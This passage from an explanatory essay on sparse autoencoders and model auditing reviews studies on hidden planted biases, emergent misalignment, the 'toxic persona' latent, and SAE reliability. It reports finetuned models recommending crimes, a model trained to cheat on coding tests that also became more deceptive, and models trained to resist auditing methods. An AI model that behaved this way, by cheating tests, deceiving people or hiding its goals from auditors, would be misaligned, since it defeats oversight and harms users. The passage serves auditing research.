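Search and interpretability may also work well together, since Anthropic found that both were key to its agents' success in the game. A single agent won 13% of the time and often lost because it fixated on an early hypothesis. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the win rate to 42%. Anthropic had used the same game to develop the agents, so they might do less well on a new one.

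### What if the training data are unavailable?

Outside auditors often can't see a model's training data, so they can't use semantic search on it. SAEs ought to be more valuable in that case, but the game provides little evidence that they would succeed alone. The team without data failed. The SAE in the original audit had been trained on the synthetic documents, which presumably helped it learn latents for the planted biases. Sheshadri and colleagues used an ordinary SAE for Llama, but they still relied on training prompts to choose the latent and on training documents to interpret it. In the later *AuditBench* comparison, SAEs gave an automated investigator little benefit.

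Auditors without access to the training data would still have alternatives to SAEs. One is to have the model continue a text about an assistant that behaves strangely, starting just where the text is about to explain why. Marks and colleagues got information about the reward model biases in 11.4% of such samples, compared with 1.2% when they had the model write the user's next message. Both methods failed almost completely on the replica after its final training stage, so it may be easy to train a model to resist them.

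Another option is to compare the model with the version from before finetuning, if the auditor can run both. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, did this using only the models' logits, the scores they give to each possible next token. For token $v$ after text $x$, they computed

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{finetuned}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{base}}(x)$$

and counted which tokens most often had the largest increases across a collection of ordinary web text. A model trained on documents about cakes may favour the word "cake" slightly even in unrelated text, although it would almost never write it there. On models with planted biases, one pass turned up words related to roughly a third of the biases. That would give an auditor a good start, although they would still have to work out what the biases had in common.

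### Emergent misalignment and the toxic persona

In early 2025, Betley and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also became malicious in conversations unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI produced the same effect by training on bad advice about health, law, cars and other subjects, with about 6,000 examples for each. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

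Wang and colleagues wanted to know what had changed inside the model. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, then ran the chat model before and after finetuning on 44 prompts that tend to bring out the misbehaviour. For each latent $i$ they computed the change in its average value,

$$\Delta_i = \bar f_i^{\,\text{after}} - \bar f_i^{\,\text{before}},$$

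and averaged this over nine misaligned models. They kept the 1,000 latents that had increased most.

A latent's activation can increase without causing misalignment, so the team steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 latents. They took the 40 that produced the most misalignment and tried 15 strengths for each, choosing the highest that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent. This narrowed the list to ten. The most effective was latent 10, named for its rank as the tenth-largest increase.

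The team worked out what the ten latents represented only after this. In pretraining text, latent 10 fired most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chats, it fired on jailbreaks, especially those asking the model to play an unscrupulous character. Its peak value distinguished these role-play jailbreaks from ordinary prompts with an AUROC of 0.96, and from other kinds of jailbreak with an AUROC of 0.93. The team named it the "toxic persona" latent. Several of the other latents related to sarcasm.

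Wang and colleagues used steering to test the latent's causal role. Adding its direction to the original model made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misbehaviour. The first result shows that the direction can cause misalignment, but many directions might do that without having any part in what finetuning did. The second is better evidence that the finetuned models depended on it. They also found that adding the direction to the original model made it better at predicting the bad advice in the training data. Training on that data would therefore tend to strengthen the latent, which helps explain how finetuning on narrow data could have such a broad effect.

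The latent is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Steering with it produced more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm latent did produce more factual errors. None of the finetuned models behaved quite like a model steered with any single latent.

### Suggesting a latent and confirming it

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) repeated the analysis on four open-weight models. The researchers compared each misaligned model with one finetuned on good advice in the same field, so that changes due only to the subject would cancel out. Most of the 200 latents with the largest increases in activation had no obvious connection to misalignment. The researchers read descriptions of the latents and chose about 30 candidates per model, looking for themes such as jailbreaks, manipulation and sarcasm.

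Only 20% of the candidates caused misalignment when the team steered with them, and the size of a latent's increase did not predict how effective it would be. Using the descriptions to choose latents did help. On Gemma 2, the chosen latents caused misalignment in an average of 4.63% of answers at their best strengths, compared with 0.06% for latents picked at random from the same top 200. The strongest latent, in Gemma 3 27B, reached 62%, above the 35% that finetuning produced. Comparing latents before and after finetuning therefore gives a shortlist worth testing, but most latents on it will not cause misalignment.

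Choosing candidates by their descriptions also depends on knowing what to look for, and both teams knew from the start that the models were misaligned. Wang and colleagues chose the latents using prompts that brought out the misbehaviour and an automated grader that could recognise it. They also tested the first step without those prompts, ranking latents on 100 examples from each finetuning dataset instead.

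| Latent | Rank using misbehaviour prompts | Rank using finetuning data |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | 10 | 58 |
| Sarcasm and satire | 31 | 45 |
| Sarcasm in fiction | 55 | 47 |
| Sarcastic advice | 89 | 73 |
| "What not to do" | 340 | 795 |
| Conflict in fiction | 274 | below 1,000 |

An auditor reading down the second list would reach the toxic persona latent after 57 others, which is feasible. But they would have to recognise its importance from its description, because the steering test needs a behaviour to score. This version also needs the finetuning data, which in this case is full of bad advice that the auditor could read directly.

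More promisingly, latent 10's activation rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. It also rose in a version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on coding tests, which scored zero on the main misalignment test but was more deceptive on others. So a latent found through one kind of misbehaviour may give early warning of another. Once the latent has been found, however, the auditor is monitoring a known direction, as a linear probe does, so a fair test would compare the latent with a probe.

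### Would a simpler comparison have found it?

The obvious simpler method is to subtract the average activation before finetuning from the average after it. If the SAE reconstructs activations well, this difference is approximately

$$\bar x^{\,\text{after}} - \bar x^{\,\text{before}} \approx \sum_i \Delta_i\, d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$. The plain difference thus contains the toxic persona, mixed together with every other change. The SAE's contribution is to split the total into parts that people can inspect and test separately.

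Labelled answers offer another way to isolate the relevant direction. Soligo and colleagues (2025) computed the difference between a misaligned model's mean activations on its misaligned and aligned answers. According to Wang and colleagues, adding this vector to an aligned model made it misaligned, and removing it from various misaligned models made them more aligned. Soligo and colleagues therefore found a direction with much the same causal role without using an SAE. But they needed examples of the misbehaviour, so someone who didn't already know about it couldn't have started with this method.

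In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues measured how finetuning changed a model's activations, without using labels or the finetuning data. They averaged the change over the first five tokens of 10,000 random web texts, translated the result into words, and also used it to steer the finetuned model. For a model misaligned by risky financial advice, the words included "stocks", "options" and "investments". An AI agent that had this evidence and could question the model worked out that the model had been trained to promote risky investments and also recommended extreme behaviour outside finance. These findings are close to what an auditor would want to know, although they don't identify a persona as the cause.

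Reading the models' outputs can also reveal a lot. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from a similar finance model and its original on 1,000 ordinary user prompts. One method used a language model to describe the differences and group them. The other ran the answers through a separate model and used an SAE on its activations to find latents that fired more often on one model's answers than on the other's. Both methods found the harmful advice. The language model method described it more plainly, and only that method detected that the finetuned model's answers were about a seventh as long as the original's.

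Even the idea of a persona could be found without an SAE. Wang and colleagues also trained reasoning models to give bad answers, and found mentions of taking on a "bad boy" persona in some of the models' written reasoning. GPT-4o doesn't write out its reasoning in this way, so the SAE may have been more useful for that model. The team says that SAEs led to progress more quickly than simpler methods of analysing activations. Their experience deserves some weight, but it isn't a controlled comparison.

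Kempf and colleagues also tried a model that secretly assumed its user was a woman, and neither of their methods found this. The assumption never appeared explicitly in the answers they collected, so no method based only on those answers could have found it. They think a method with access to the model's internals plausibly could have. Hidden behaviours like this are a better test of SAEs than emergent misalignment, which is easy to see once someone asks the right questions.

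Planted behaviours may be too easy for all of these methods to find. Minder and colleagues found that mixing ordinary text into the finetuning data removed most of the traces they had relied on. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that the way researchers train in a behaviour can make it much easier or harder to read from the model. Wang and colleagues note that their own finetuning was brief and narrow and the misbehaviour was prominent, so the responsible latents were likely to be among those that changed most.

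## Finding concepts that nobody specified in advance

Peng and colleagues use their distinction between concepts as inputs and concepts as outputs to explain why SAEs failed at some tasks and succeeded at others. The 113-task study, AxBench and the unlearning experiments, where SAEs did poorly, all started from a concept that someone had already named. In the studies where SAEs succeeded, the concept was the output. For example, researchers asked which concepts a model represents while it adds two numbers.

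Someone who can name a concept has more direct ways to act on it than using an SAE. Prompting, for example, works well for steering because developers train language models to follow instructions. Peng and colleagues say only that the negative results shouldn't discourage people from using SAEs for discovery. They don't dismiss SAEs for known concepts, and they cite Arad and colleagues' steering results as a sign of progress.

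This seems right, but it doesn't establish that SAEs are good at discovery. A language model can also propose candidate concepts. When Kempf and colleagues looked for differences between two models, the method had to produce the concept, and an SAE still did no better than a language model overall.

### A modest sense of "unknown"

Peng and colleagues call a concept unknown if the researcher could not have named it as the answer to their question. Even a familiar concept such as surprise is unknown in this sense if the researcher didn't know that surprise in a headline attracts clicks.

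Finding such a concept is much easier than finding a danger nobody suspected. The headline researcher already has a question and a click rate for every headline, so they can search for concepts that predict clicks. Someone looking for an unsuspected danger doesn't know which behaviour to measure.

One of Peng and colleagues' examples comes closer to a real danger. Movva and others used SAEs to find features of an answer that predicted whether people preferred it, using the human preference data that developers train chat models on. They found that people often preferred toxic answers. A developer would want to know this, and might not have thought to check. But the search still had a target, since the data recorded which answer people had chosen.

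### From headlines to hypotheses

The main evidence comes from Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*. The five people who wrote it also wrote the position paper. Their method, HypotheSAEs, needs a collection of texts and a value of some target variable for each one:

1. Convert each text into an embedding, a single list of 1,536 numbers, and train an SAE on the embeddings. About a thousand latents are enough, because the SAE only has to cover one subject area.
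2. Predict the target from the latents with a regression whose L1 penalty sets most weights to zero. Adjust the penalty until the desired number of latents remains, such as 20.
3. Show GPT-4o ten texts on which a latent is high and ten on which it is low, and ask what concept separates them. Do this three times and keep the description that best predicts the latent on other texts.
4. Have a cheaper model, GPT-4o-mini, mark which held-out texts contain each named concept, and test whether the marks predict the target.

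Something can get lost when a latent becomes a phrase. Movva and colleagues prove a limit on how much. Let $Z$ record whether a latent fires on a text, $C$ whether the text contains the named concept, and $Y$ the target, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. They measure how well the latent predicts the target by

$$S(Z) = \big|\,E[Y \mid Z=1] - E[Y \mid Z=0]\,\big|,$$

the difference in the average target between texts where it fires and texts where it doesn't. $S(C)$ is the same for the named concept. Then

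$$|S(C) - S(Z)| \le \frac{1-m}{q}.$$

Here $m$ is how often the concept is present when the latent fires or how often the latent fires when the concept is present, whichever is smaller. The denominator $q$ is the smaller of the share of texts without the concept and the share where the latent does not fire. If the latent and the concept each occur in 10% of texts and $m$ is 0.9, the two scores can differ by at most 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11.

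This explains why accurate descriptions matter, but it guarantees little in practice. The descriptions in the main experiments had an average F1 score, which combines the two shares, of 0.84. With $m$ at 0.84, the possible loss is about 0.18, which is larger than 14 of the 15 effects the team eventually found for headlines. The evidence that a hypothesis is good therefore has to come from the test on held-out data.

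### How well the hypotheses held up

The team used three real datasets. The first came from the news site Upworthy, which had randomly shown readers one of two headlines for the same article and recorded the clicks. The second contained Yelp restaurant reviews with their star ratings, and the third contained speeches from the US Congress of 2005 to 2007, labeled with the speaker's party.

HypotheSAEs was tested against three other methods. BERTopic groups embeddings into topics, which a language model then names. NLParam trains a small neural network to predict the target and has a language model describe its neurons. HypoGeniC shows a language model labelled examples and asks it for hypotheses directly. Each method produced 20 hypotheses per dataset. A hypothesis counted as significant if it helped predict the target on held-out texts alongside the other 19, after a correction for testing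 20 at once.

| Method | Headlines | Yelp | Congress | Total out of 60 | Cost on Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 | $1.29 |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 | $69.92 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 | $0.19 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 | $11.02 |

A method scores higher on this count if it finds many distinct concepts. The gap was narrower on overall prediction, where all 20 HypotheSAEs concepts together predicted the more popular headline with an AUROC of 0.69, against 0.66 for NLParam. HypoGeniC predicted Yelp ratings slightly better than HypotheSAEs, but it relied partly on hypotheses that more or less restate the rating, such as that a review "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience". HypotheSAEs found that bad reviews mention food poisoning, aggressive staff or dishonest business practices.

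Three researchers also rated the significant hypotheses for the headlines and Congress datasets. By majority vote, 24 of the 30 from HypotheSAEs were helpful and 29 were interpretable. Twenty-three were both, compared with 7 from BERTopic, the second-best method.

Movva and colleagues then tested whether the method added anything to earlier research. A well-known study of Congress listed 300 two- and three-word phrases typical of one party or the other. Counts of those phrases predicted a speaker's party with an AUROC of 0.61, and adding 33 significant hypotheses from a larger run of HypotheSAEs raised it to 0.74. The hypotheses were also easier to interpret. The earlier study linked the phrase "oil companies" to Democrats without showing whether Democrats supported or opposed the companies, while the matching hypothesis was that the speaker criticises oil companies.

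To measure how much the SAE contributed to this success, the team ran the same procedure without one, selecting entries of the embeddings directly, principal components, or neurons from a small network trained on the target. The best of these variants produced 30 significant hypotheses out of 60, so adding the SAE gave a substantial gain of 15. But this variant also did better than all three competing methods, so some of the lead over them came from other parts of the procedure.

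The findings are modest. Individually, the 15 headline concepts had AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.58, and an editor could have guessed several of the findings, such as that pictures attract clicks and politics doesn't. Upworthy assigned headlines at random, so a difference in clicks must come from the headline, but it may come from another feature of the headline that tends to accompany the named concept. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) addresses part of this problem by letting researchers account for other variables when they select latents. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) instead takes its candidate concepts from an SAE already trained on outside text and tests many of them together.

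The comparison with language models is also dated. HypoGeniC used GPT-4o-mini to propose hypotheses. To keep costs down, Movva and colleagues gave HypoGeniC and NLParam at most 20,000 training texts, though this covered the whole headline set. They argued that a language model can consider only a few examples at a time. This was reasonable in early 2025, but models have improved a great deal since, and a new comparison could well be closer.

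### Why an unreliable latent does less harm

Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 headlines express surprise, and a latent for surprise fires on only 600 of them. A detector built on this latent would miss the other 400. But HypotheSAEs uses the latent only to come up with the word "surprise". A language model or a person can then look for surprise in all 10,000 headlines, including the 400 the latent missed.

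The same check catches bad descriptions. If a latent responds to exclamation marks but GPT-4o calls it "surprise", the annotations for surprise will probably fail to predict clicks, and the researcher will drop the hypothesis. Peng and colleagues give this as a reason known faults of SAEs do less damage in discovery than in detection or steering. Kantamneni and colleagues' "living room" latent didn't respond to French, but it would still have led someone to the right concept.

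However, the check catches only false leads. It won't reveal that an important concept has been missed because the dictionary has no latent for it, or has one too unreliable for the regression to select. The check also requires someone to recognise the concept. Researchers can easily recognise surprise in a headline, but to recognise strategic deception they would need trustworthy labels that they don't yet have. The check is therefore weakest for some of the concepts that matter most to safety.

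### Searching training data and model outputs

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the idea to text that language models learn from or write. They passed each document through a "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and recorded the highest value each latent reached in the document, in effect giving it thousands of tags. The reader doesn't have to be the model that wrote the text, so the method also works on the output of closed models.

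To compare datasets, the team looked for the tags whose frequency differed most. Grok 4 clarified ambiguities more often than nine other leading models, by 20 percentage points. When a riddle about a carton of eggs ended by asking how many had left "the basket", Grok 4 pointed out that nobody had mentioned a basket. The SAE found larger differences than language models did when asked to describe the same answers, at between a half and an eighth of the cost, partly because the tags can be reused in every later comparison.

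The toolkit can also look for concepts that occur together unexpectedly, which needs no target variable and so comes closer to a search for unknown unknowns. For latents $i$ and $j$ the team computed

$$\text{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\ln \dfrac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}}{-\ln p(i,j)},$$

where $p(i)$ is the share of documents with tag $i$ and $p(i,j)$ the share with both. The result is 0 for unrelated tags and 1 for tags that always occur together. If one tag appears in 1% of documents, another in 2%, and every document with the first also has the second, it is 0.85. Most high scores are boring, since "dog" and "pet" naturally go together, so the team kept only pairs whose descriptions had little in common.

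In one test, ten odd documents, including Croatian texts full of emojis, were added to 990 ordinary ones. The SAE recovered the planted combinations. A language model that read the whole collection found them only sometimes, depending on the order of the documents.

The best real example comes from the data used to finetune Tulu 3, an open model based on Llama 3.1 8B. In a sample of 10,000 training examples, tags for mathematics and lists in the prompt often appeared with a tag for hope in the answer. Reading the examples showed that many answers to maths problems contained the sentence "I hope it is correct", a pattern the language model baseline had missed. Tests on new prompts showed that Tulu 3 had learned to use the sentence, especially for problems that had several parts and featured a character, including some coding problems. A version of Llama 3.1 8B with different finetuning never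 used it.

One of the toolkit's successes doesn't fit Peng and colleagues' distinction. In retrieval, the concept is an input, because the user starts with a known property and looks for documents that have it, but the SAE still generally matched or beat other search methods. When the team searched for a model "stuck in repetitive loop", ordinary embeddings returned a document about loops, while the SAE returned one that repeated itself.

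Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on which latents the SAE has learned, and that SAEs take more compute to run than ordinary embeddings. The SAE has 65,536 latents, but the team found descriptions for only 61,521. They suggest that Goodfire, which trained the SAE, had removed many latents for harmful concepts. Losing those latents is a handicap in a search for dangerous behaviour, though it hardly matters for finding verbal habits.

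Kempf and colleagues later compared a modified version of the toolkit's method with an improved language model baseline. One of their tests used two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose differences Google had not documented. Both methods detected that the newer version used more tables, and a direct count confirmed that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. The baseline's hypothesis was that the newer version "uses tables to present organized and structured information", while the SAE method's was that it used more pipe and hyphen characters, which draw such tables. Only the SAE method explicitly identified the increase in mathematical notation. Across all tests, the two methods' hypotheses were about equally accurate and interesting, but the SAE's were consistently more literal.

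These results don't necessarily conflict with the earlier ones. Jiang and colleagues' SAE had its clearest advantage when they compared one model with many others, whereas Kempf and colleagues compared only pairs. The SAE may still be the better choice for large comparisons, particularly on cost, but nobody has shown that it beats the improved baseline in that setting.

### Facts about texts and facts about models

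Much of this work discovers facts about texts. For example, the finding that surprise attracts clicks is about headlines and their readers. It would hold even if the SAE had completely misrepresented how the embedding model works, including whether the model uses a concept of surprise in its own computation. Jiang and colleagues say explicitly that they are interpreting data, unlike researchers who train an SAE on the model they want to understand.

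Studying texts can lead to discoveries about models, as when a pattern in Tulu 3's training data led to the discovery of a habit in the model. The SAE provided only the hypothesis, and the evidence for the habit came from running Tulu 3 on new prompts.

Peng and colleagues also cite an example of discovery inside a model. In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how a language model wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" and second in "rabbit". Using a close relative of the SAE, they found that a feature for "rabbit" was already active when the model had just finished the first line, which suggested that it had chosen the rhyme before writing the second. Intervening on the model confirmed this. Lindsey and colleagues also found that the model added 36 and 59 by combining a feature for adding about 40 to about 50 with a feature for sums ending in 5.

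These discoveries about computation would have been hard to guess in advance, and they are much better evidence for the original hopes of interpretability than findings about headlines. But Lindsey and colleagues chose the tasks and knew which behaviour they were explaining, so these examples fall well short of finding an unsuspected danger.

Rajamanoharan, who has doubts about SAEs as a source of hypotheses, pointed out to Marks that some alternatives need only limited access to a model or can be used without much work up front. A reader model with a ready-made SAE largely shares both advantages. But it processes only the text, so it would miss a behaviour like the unspoken gender assumption in Kempf and colleagues' test. An SAE trained on the model itself might find that assumption, though this would require full access to the model and a lot of training.

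Rajamanoharan thought that black-box methods could already answer many questions about why a model does something. He still considered interpretability worthwhile, because those methods might stop being enough. In the meantime, he recommended always trying strong baselines and getting excited about interpretability only when it helps with a problem that is hard to solve with those baselines.

### How much of the value lies in discovery?

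People disagree about what interpretability is for, and so about how much discovery is worth, even if SAEs turn out to be good at it. Nanda wrote that most of the attractive uses of SAEs were in discovery and hypothesis generation. He leaned towards making these the field's central focus, but saw good arguments either way. Marks's rough personal guess was that only about 35% of interpretability's expected value lies in finding problems that nobody had anticipated.

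Marks expects overseeing a model's cognition to be more valuable when the available data can't isolate the part that matters. Suppose a model might report either what it believes is correct or what it thinks the human believes is correct. When the human is right, both strategies give the same answer. When the human is wrong, they label the wrong answer as correct. Training on this person's labels therefore can't favor the first strategy over the second, however many labels there are. Anyone can describe the two strategies, but data that separate them are hard to get.

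### Removing a gender cue

Marks's example of such a case is the classifier for professors and nurses that had learned gender instead. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* describes the experiment and its weaknesses. The classifier was a linear probe on the activations of a very small language model. Marks and colleagues corrected it with a method called SHIFT. They ranked SAE latents by their effect on the classifier, looked at what the top ones responded to, and switched off those related to gender. They then trained the classifier further on the same biased biographies. The test set contained men and women in both professions.

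| Classifier | Accuracy on the test set |
|---|---|
| Trained on biased biographies | 63% |
| After switching off 55 latents | 88.5% |
| After further training on biased biographies | 93% |
| Trained on balanced biographies | 93% |
| Gendered words deleted before training, layer 4 | 86.5% |
| Gendered words deleted before training, layer 1 | 93.7% |

SHIFT matched the classifier trained on balanced data. Marks isn't sure that interpretability helped discover the gender cue, but he was impressed that people could remove a known cue without data that isolated it.

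The last two rows use no SAE. They show ordinary probes trained on the biographies after pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" were deleted. The probe at the layer SHIFT's probe had used did slightly worse than SHIFT, and the one at an earlier layer did just as well. Also, 10 of SHIFT's 55 latents came from the model's initial lookup of each word, before any layer had processed it. Switching off those 10 alone gave 85.6%, most of the benefit of switching off all 55. In this experiment, using the SAE seems to have had largely the same effect as deleting words, which is simpler.

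Marks accepted that deletion works as well as SHIFT here. He also worried that SHIFT might work only because it amounts to deleting words, in which case it would fail wherever deletion fails. But he thought the general argument still held, because some cues would remain no matter which words were deleted, and few other methods address the problem.

The commenter's objection that people could create the missing data holds for the biographies, since male nurses and female professors aren't hard to find. It is less convincing for a model that might be reporting what the human believes. Researchers could distinguish that strategy from reporting the truth by writing questions they know the answer to and having the user express a mistaken belief. But this works only for questions that people can already answer, and oversight matters most for the ones they can't. Marks's case therefore depends on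 how well a classifier trained on easy questions works on hard ones. The deception probes give some reason to think it may work badly, since they learned from simple statements of fact and often failed in more elaborate situations.

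## Testing autoencoders against known features and random baselines

An SAE can help discover the unexpected only if its dictionary contains a reasonable share of what a model represents and its latents reflect structure that the model really has. Since a language model's true features are unknown, Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs indirectly. They made artificial activations from features they had chosen, and they compared ordinary SAEs on real activations with SAEs that stayed partly random throughout training.

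### Planted features

The artificial activations had 100 dimensions and contained 3,200 features, each with a random direction. About 20 features were active at a time. The team gave each SAE 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, which matched the data. In the more realistic version of the test, the most common features fired about 20,000 times as often as the rarest.

All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance in these activations. TopK SAEs recovered 43% of the features, but JumpReLU SAEs and two newer designs, BatchTopK and Matryoshka, recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common features.

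High explained variance and low recovery are compatible because common features account for most of the variance. Suppose a model has 100 features of equal strength in perpendicular directions. Eight of them each fire on 10% of tokens, and the other 92 each fire on 0.3%. A feature that fires with probability $p$ contributes $p(1-p)$ to the variance, so the two groups contribute

$$8 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.72 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 92 \times 0.003 \times 0.997 \approx 0.28.$$

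An SAE that learns the eight common features perfectly and ignores the rest explains 72% of the variance while recovering 8% of the features.

An SAE can also rebuild a feature from the wrong directions. The team measured recovery by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two perpendicular latents that each have a cosine similarity of 0.6 to a feature can together rebuild $0.6^2 + 0.6^2 = 72\%$ of its squared length, although neither is close to it. This probably happened a lot in the experiment, since the most common 7% to 9% of features produced only about 50% to 59% of the firings. The effect is clearer in a version where all features were equally common. There, the BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, which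 the team attributes to its strict limit on active latents.

Explained variance is therefore a poor guide to whether an SAE has found the right features. A weekend experiment in *StefanHex's Shortform* tested simple clustering, which replaces each activation with the average of its group. Clustering explained 72% to 87% of the variance in real activations, which is comparable to basic SAEs.

### Partly random SAEs on real activations

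For the other test, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, along with three baselines:

- a frozen decoder, in which the latents' directions are random and never change, so the SAE learns only when each latent should fire
- a frozen encoder, in which each latent responds to a random direction, and the SAE learns only its threshold and what it adds to the reconstruction
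- a soft-frozen decoder, in which the directions start out random and can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to where they started

The team compared them on several standard measures. Probing accuracy shows how well a classifier can detect a concept from one latent or five, with 0.5 for guessing. Causal editing changes latents to alter one fact and leave others alone, for example making the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B:

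| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Frozen decoder | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Probing, one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Probing, five latents | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The interpretability score, which is how accurately automated descriptions predicted where latents fire, averaged 0.90 for ordinary SAEs and 0.88 for soft-frozen ones.

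The paper's claim that the baselines match ordinary trained SAEs is somewhat too strong. No single baseline matched them on every measure, as the frozen decoder had the best probing score and the soft-frozen decoder had the best editing score. Across both models and all the baselines, ordinary SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-latent probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing, and they always explained more variance.

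The soft-frozen baseline is also less random than it sounds. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still reach 0.6 with a true feature, and the baseline's encoder can learn freely. But tightening the limit to 0.95, which lowers the possible similarity to a true feature from 0.6 to about 0.31, only reduced the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64, so most of the baseline's success doesn't depend on the extra movement allowed by the looser limit.

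The frozen encoder is the most relevant baseline for discovery, because people work out what a latent means from the texts where it fires. Only about 30% of its latents had an interpretability score above 0.7, so training seems to make latents much easier to describe. Still, it is surprising that so many random latents were describable. The team attributes the probing results to some of the tens of thousands of latents in a dictionary matching a concept by chance.

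In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing from text, and got latents about as interpretable as those from trained transformers. One reply, in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, is that SAEs on random models mostly find latents for single tokens, which are the easiest kind to describe. Trained models also have richer latents, such as ones that track a token's position. This is a good defence of SAEs, but the average interpretability score still doesn't distinguish trained models from random ones.

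A study that reports a probing accuracy of 0.72 as evidence of meaningful latents should therefore compare it with the random baseline of about 0.69 rather than with the 0.5 expected from guessing. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the measures rather than a verdict on SAEs. The criticism applies less to studies that check each finding on new data. For instance, the hypotheses from HypotheSAEs predicted clicks or ratings on held-out texts, and that result holds however the hypotheses were generated. But nobody has shown how many good hypotheses a partly random SAE would have produced in that experiment, so it is less certain how much the learned dictionary contributed.

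### Different seeds, different dictionaries

The random seed sets an SAE's initial weights. If SAEs found a model's true features, the seed should hardly affect which features they learn. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their seeds. They paired up the latents of two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. They counted a feature as shared if both methods chose the same pair, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

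On Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with about 131,000 latents shared only 30% of their features. On the much smaller Pythia 160M the figure was 42%, and among nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Many of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One SAE had a latent for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, with a description score of 0.865. The most similar latent in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words. So the unmatched latents aren't simply noise, and each SAE misses some concepts that another would find. An auditor could train several SAEs and pool them, but on these figures each additional SAE would still add latents that the others lack.

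How much SAEs trained from different seeds agree depends on their design. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies had found more than 90% agreement between smaller L1 SAEs on GPT-2. Longer training also increases agreement. Liu found in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* that, on a small transformer trained for modular arithmetic, reconstruction stopped improving after about 20 passes through the data, while agreement between seeds kept rising for more than 1,000. Someone who stops training when the reconstruction looks good may therefore stop far too early to get consistent features.

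### Feature absorption

Even when an SAE has a latent for the right concept, absorption can keep that latent from firing. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a "starts with S" latent in one of DeepMind's Gemma Scope SAEs that does not fire on "short".

The pressure for sparsity causes absorption. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions and both are present at strength 1. Two separate latents need a total activity of 2 to represent the word. A single latent that points halfway between the two directions reconstructs the same activation perfectly with an activity of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Since "short" always starts with S, the SAE loses no accuracy by including the "starts with S" direction in the "short" latent and leaving the general "starts with S" latent inactive on that word.

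The language model still used the information. Switching off the "short" latent strongly affected the model's ability to name the word's first letter, but this effect disappeared once the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the latent. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the size or sparsity didn't solve it. They warn that absorption makes latents unreliable for tracking something like deception. A "deception" latent might work on every example a researcher tries and still fail to activate on one specific kind of deception that has its own latent.

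### What Matryoshka SAEs change

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, designed an SAE to counter this. Like a set of Russian dolls, it contains several dictionaries of increasing size, each made up of the first $m$ latents. Training adds up their reconstruction errors,

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|^2,$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents alone. Suppose "starts with S" is in the smallest dictionary and "short" only in a larger one. The smallest dictionary has to rebuild the word "short" without its special latent, so "starts with S" can't go silent there without increasing the error. On Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption and did better at probing and at removing chosen concepts, with slightly worse reconstruction.

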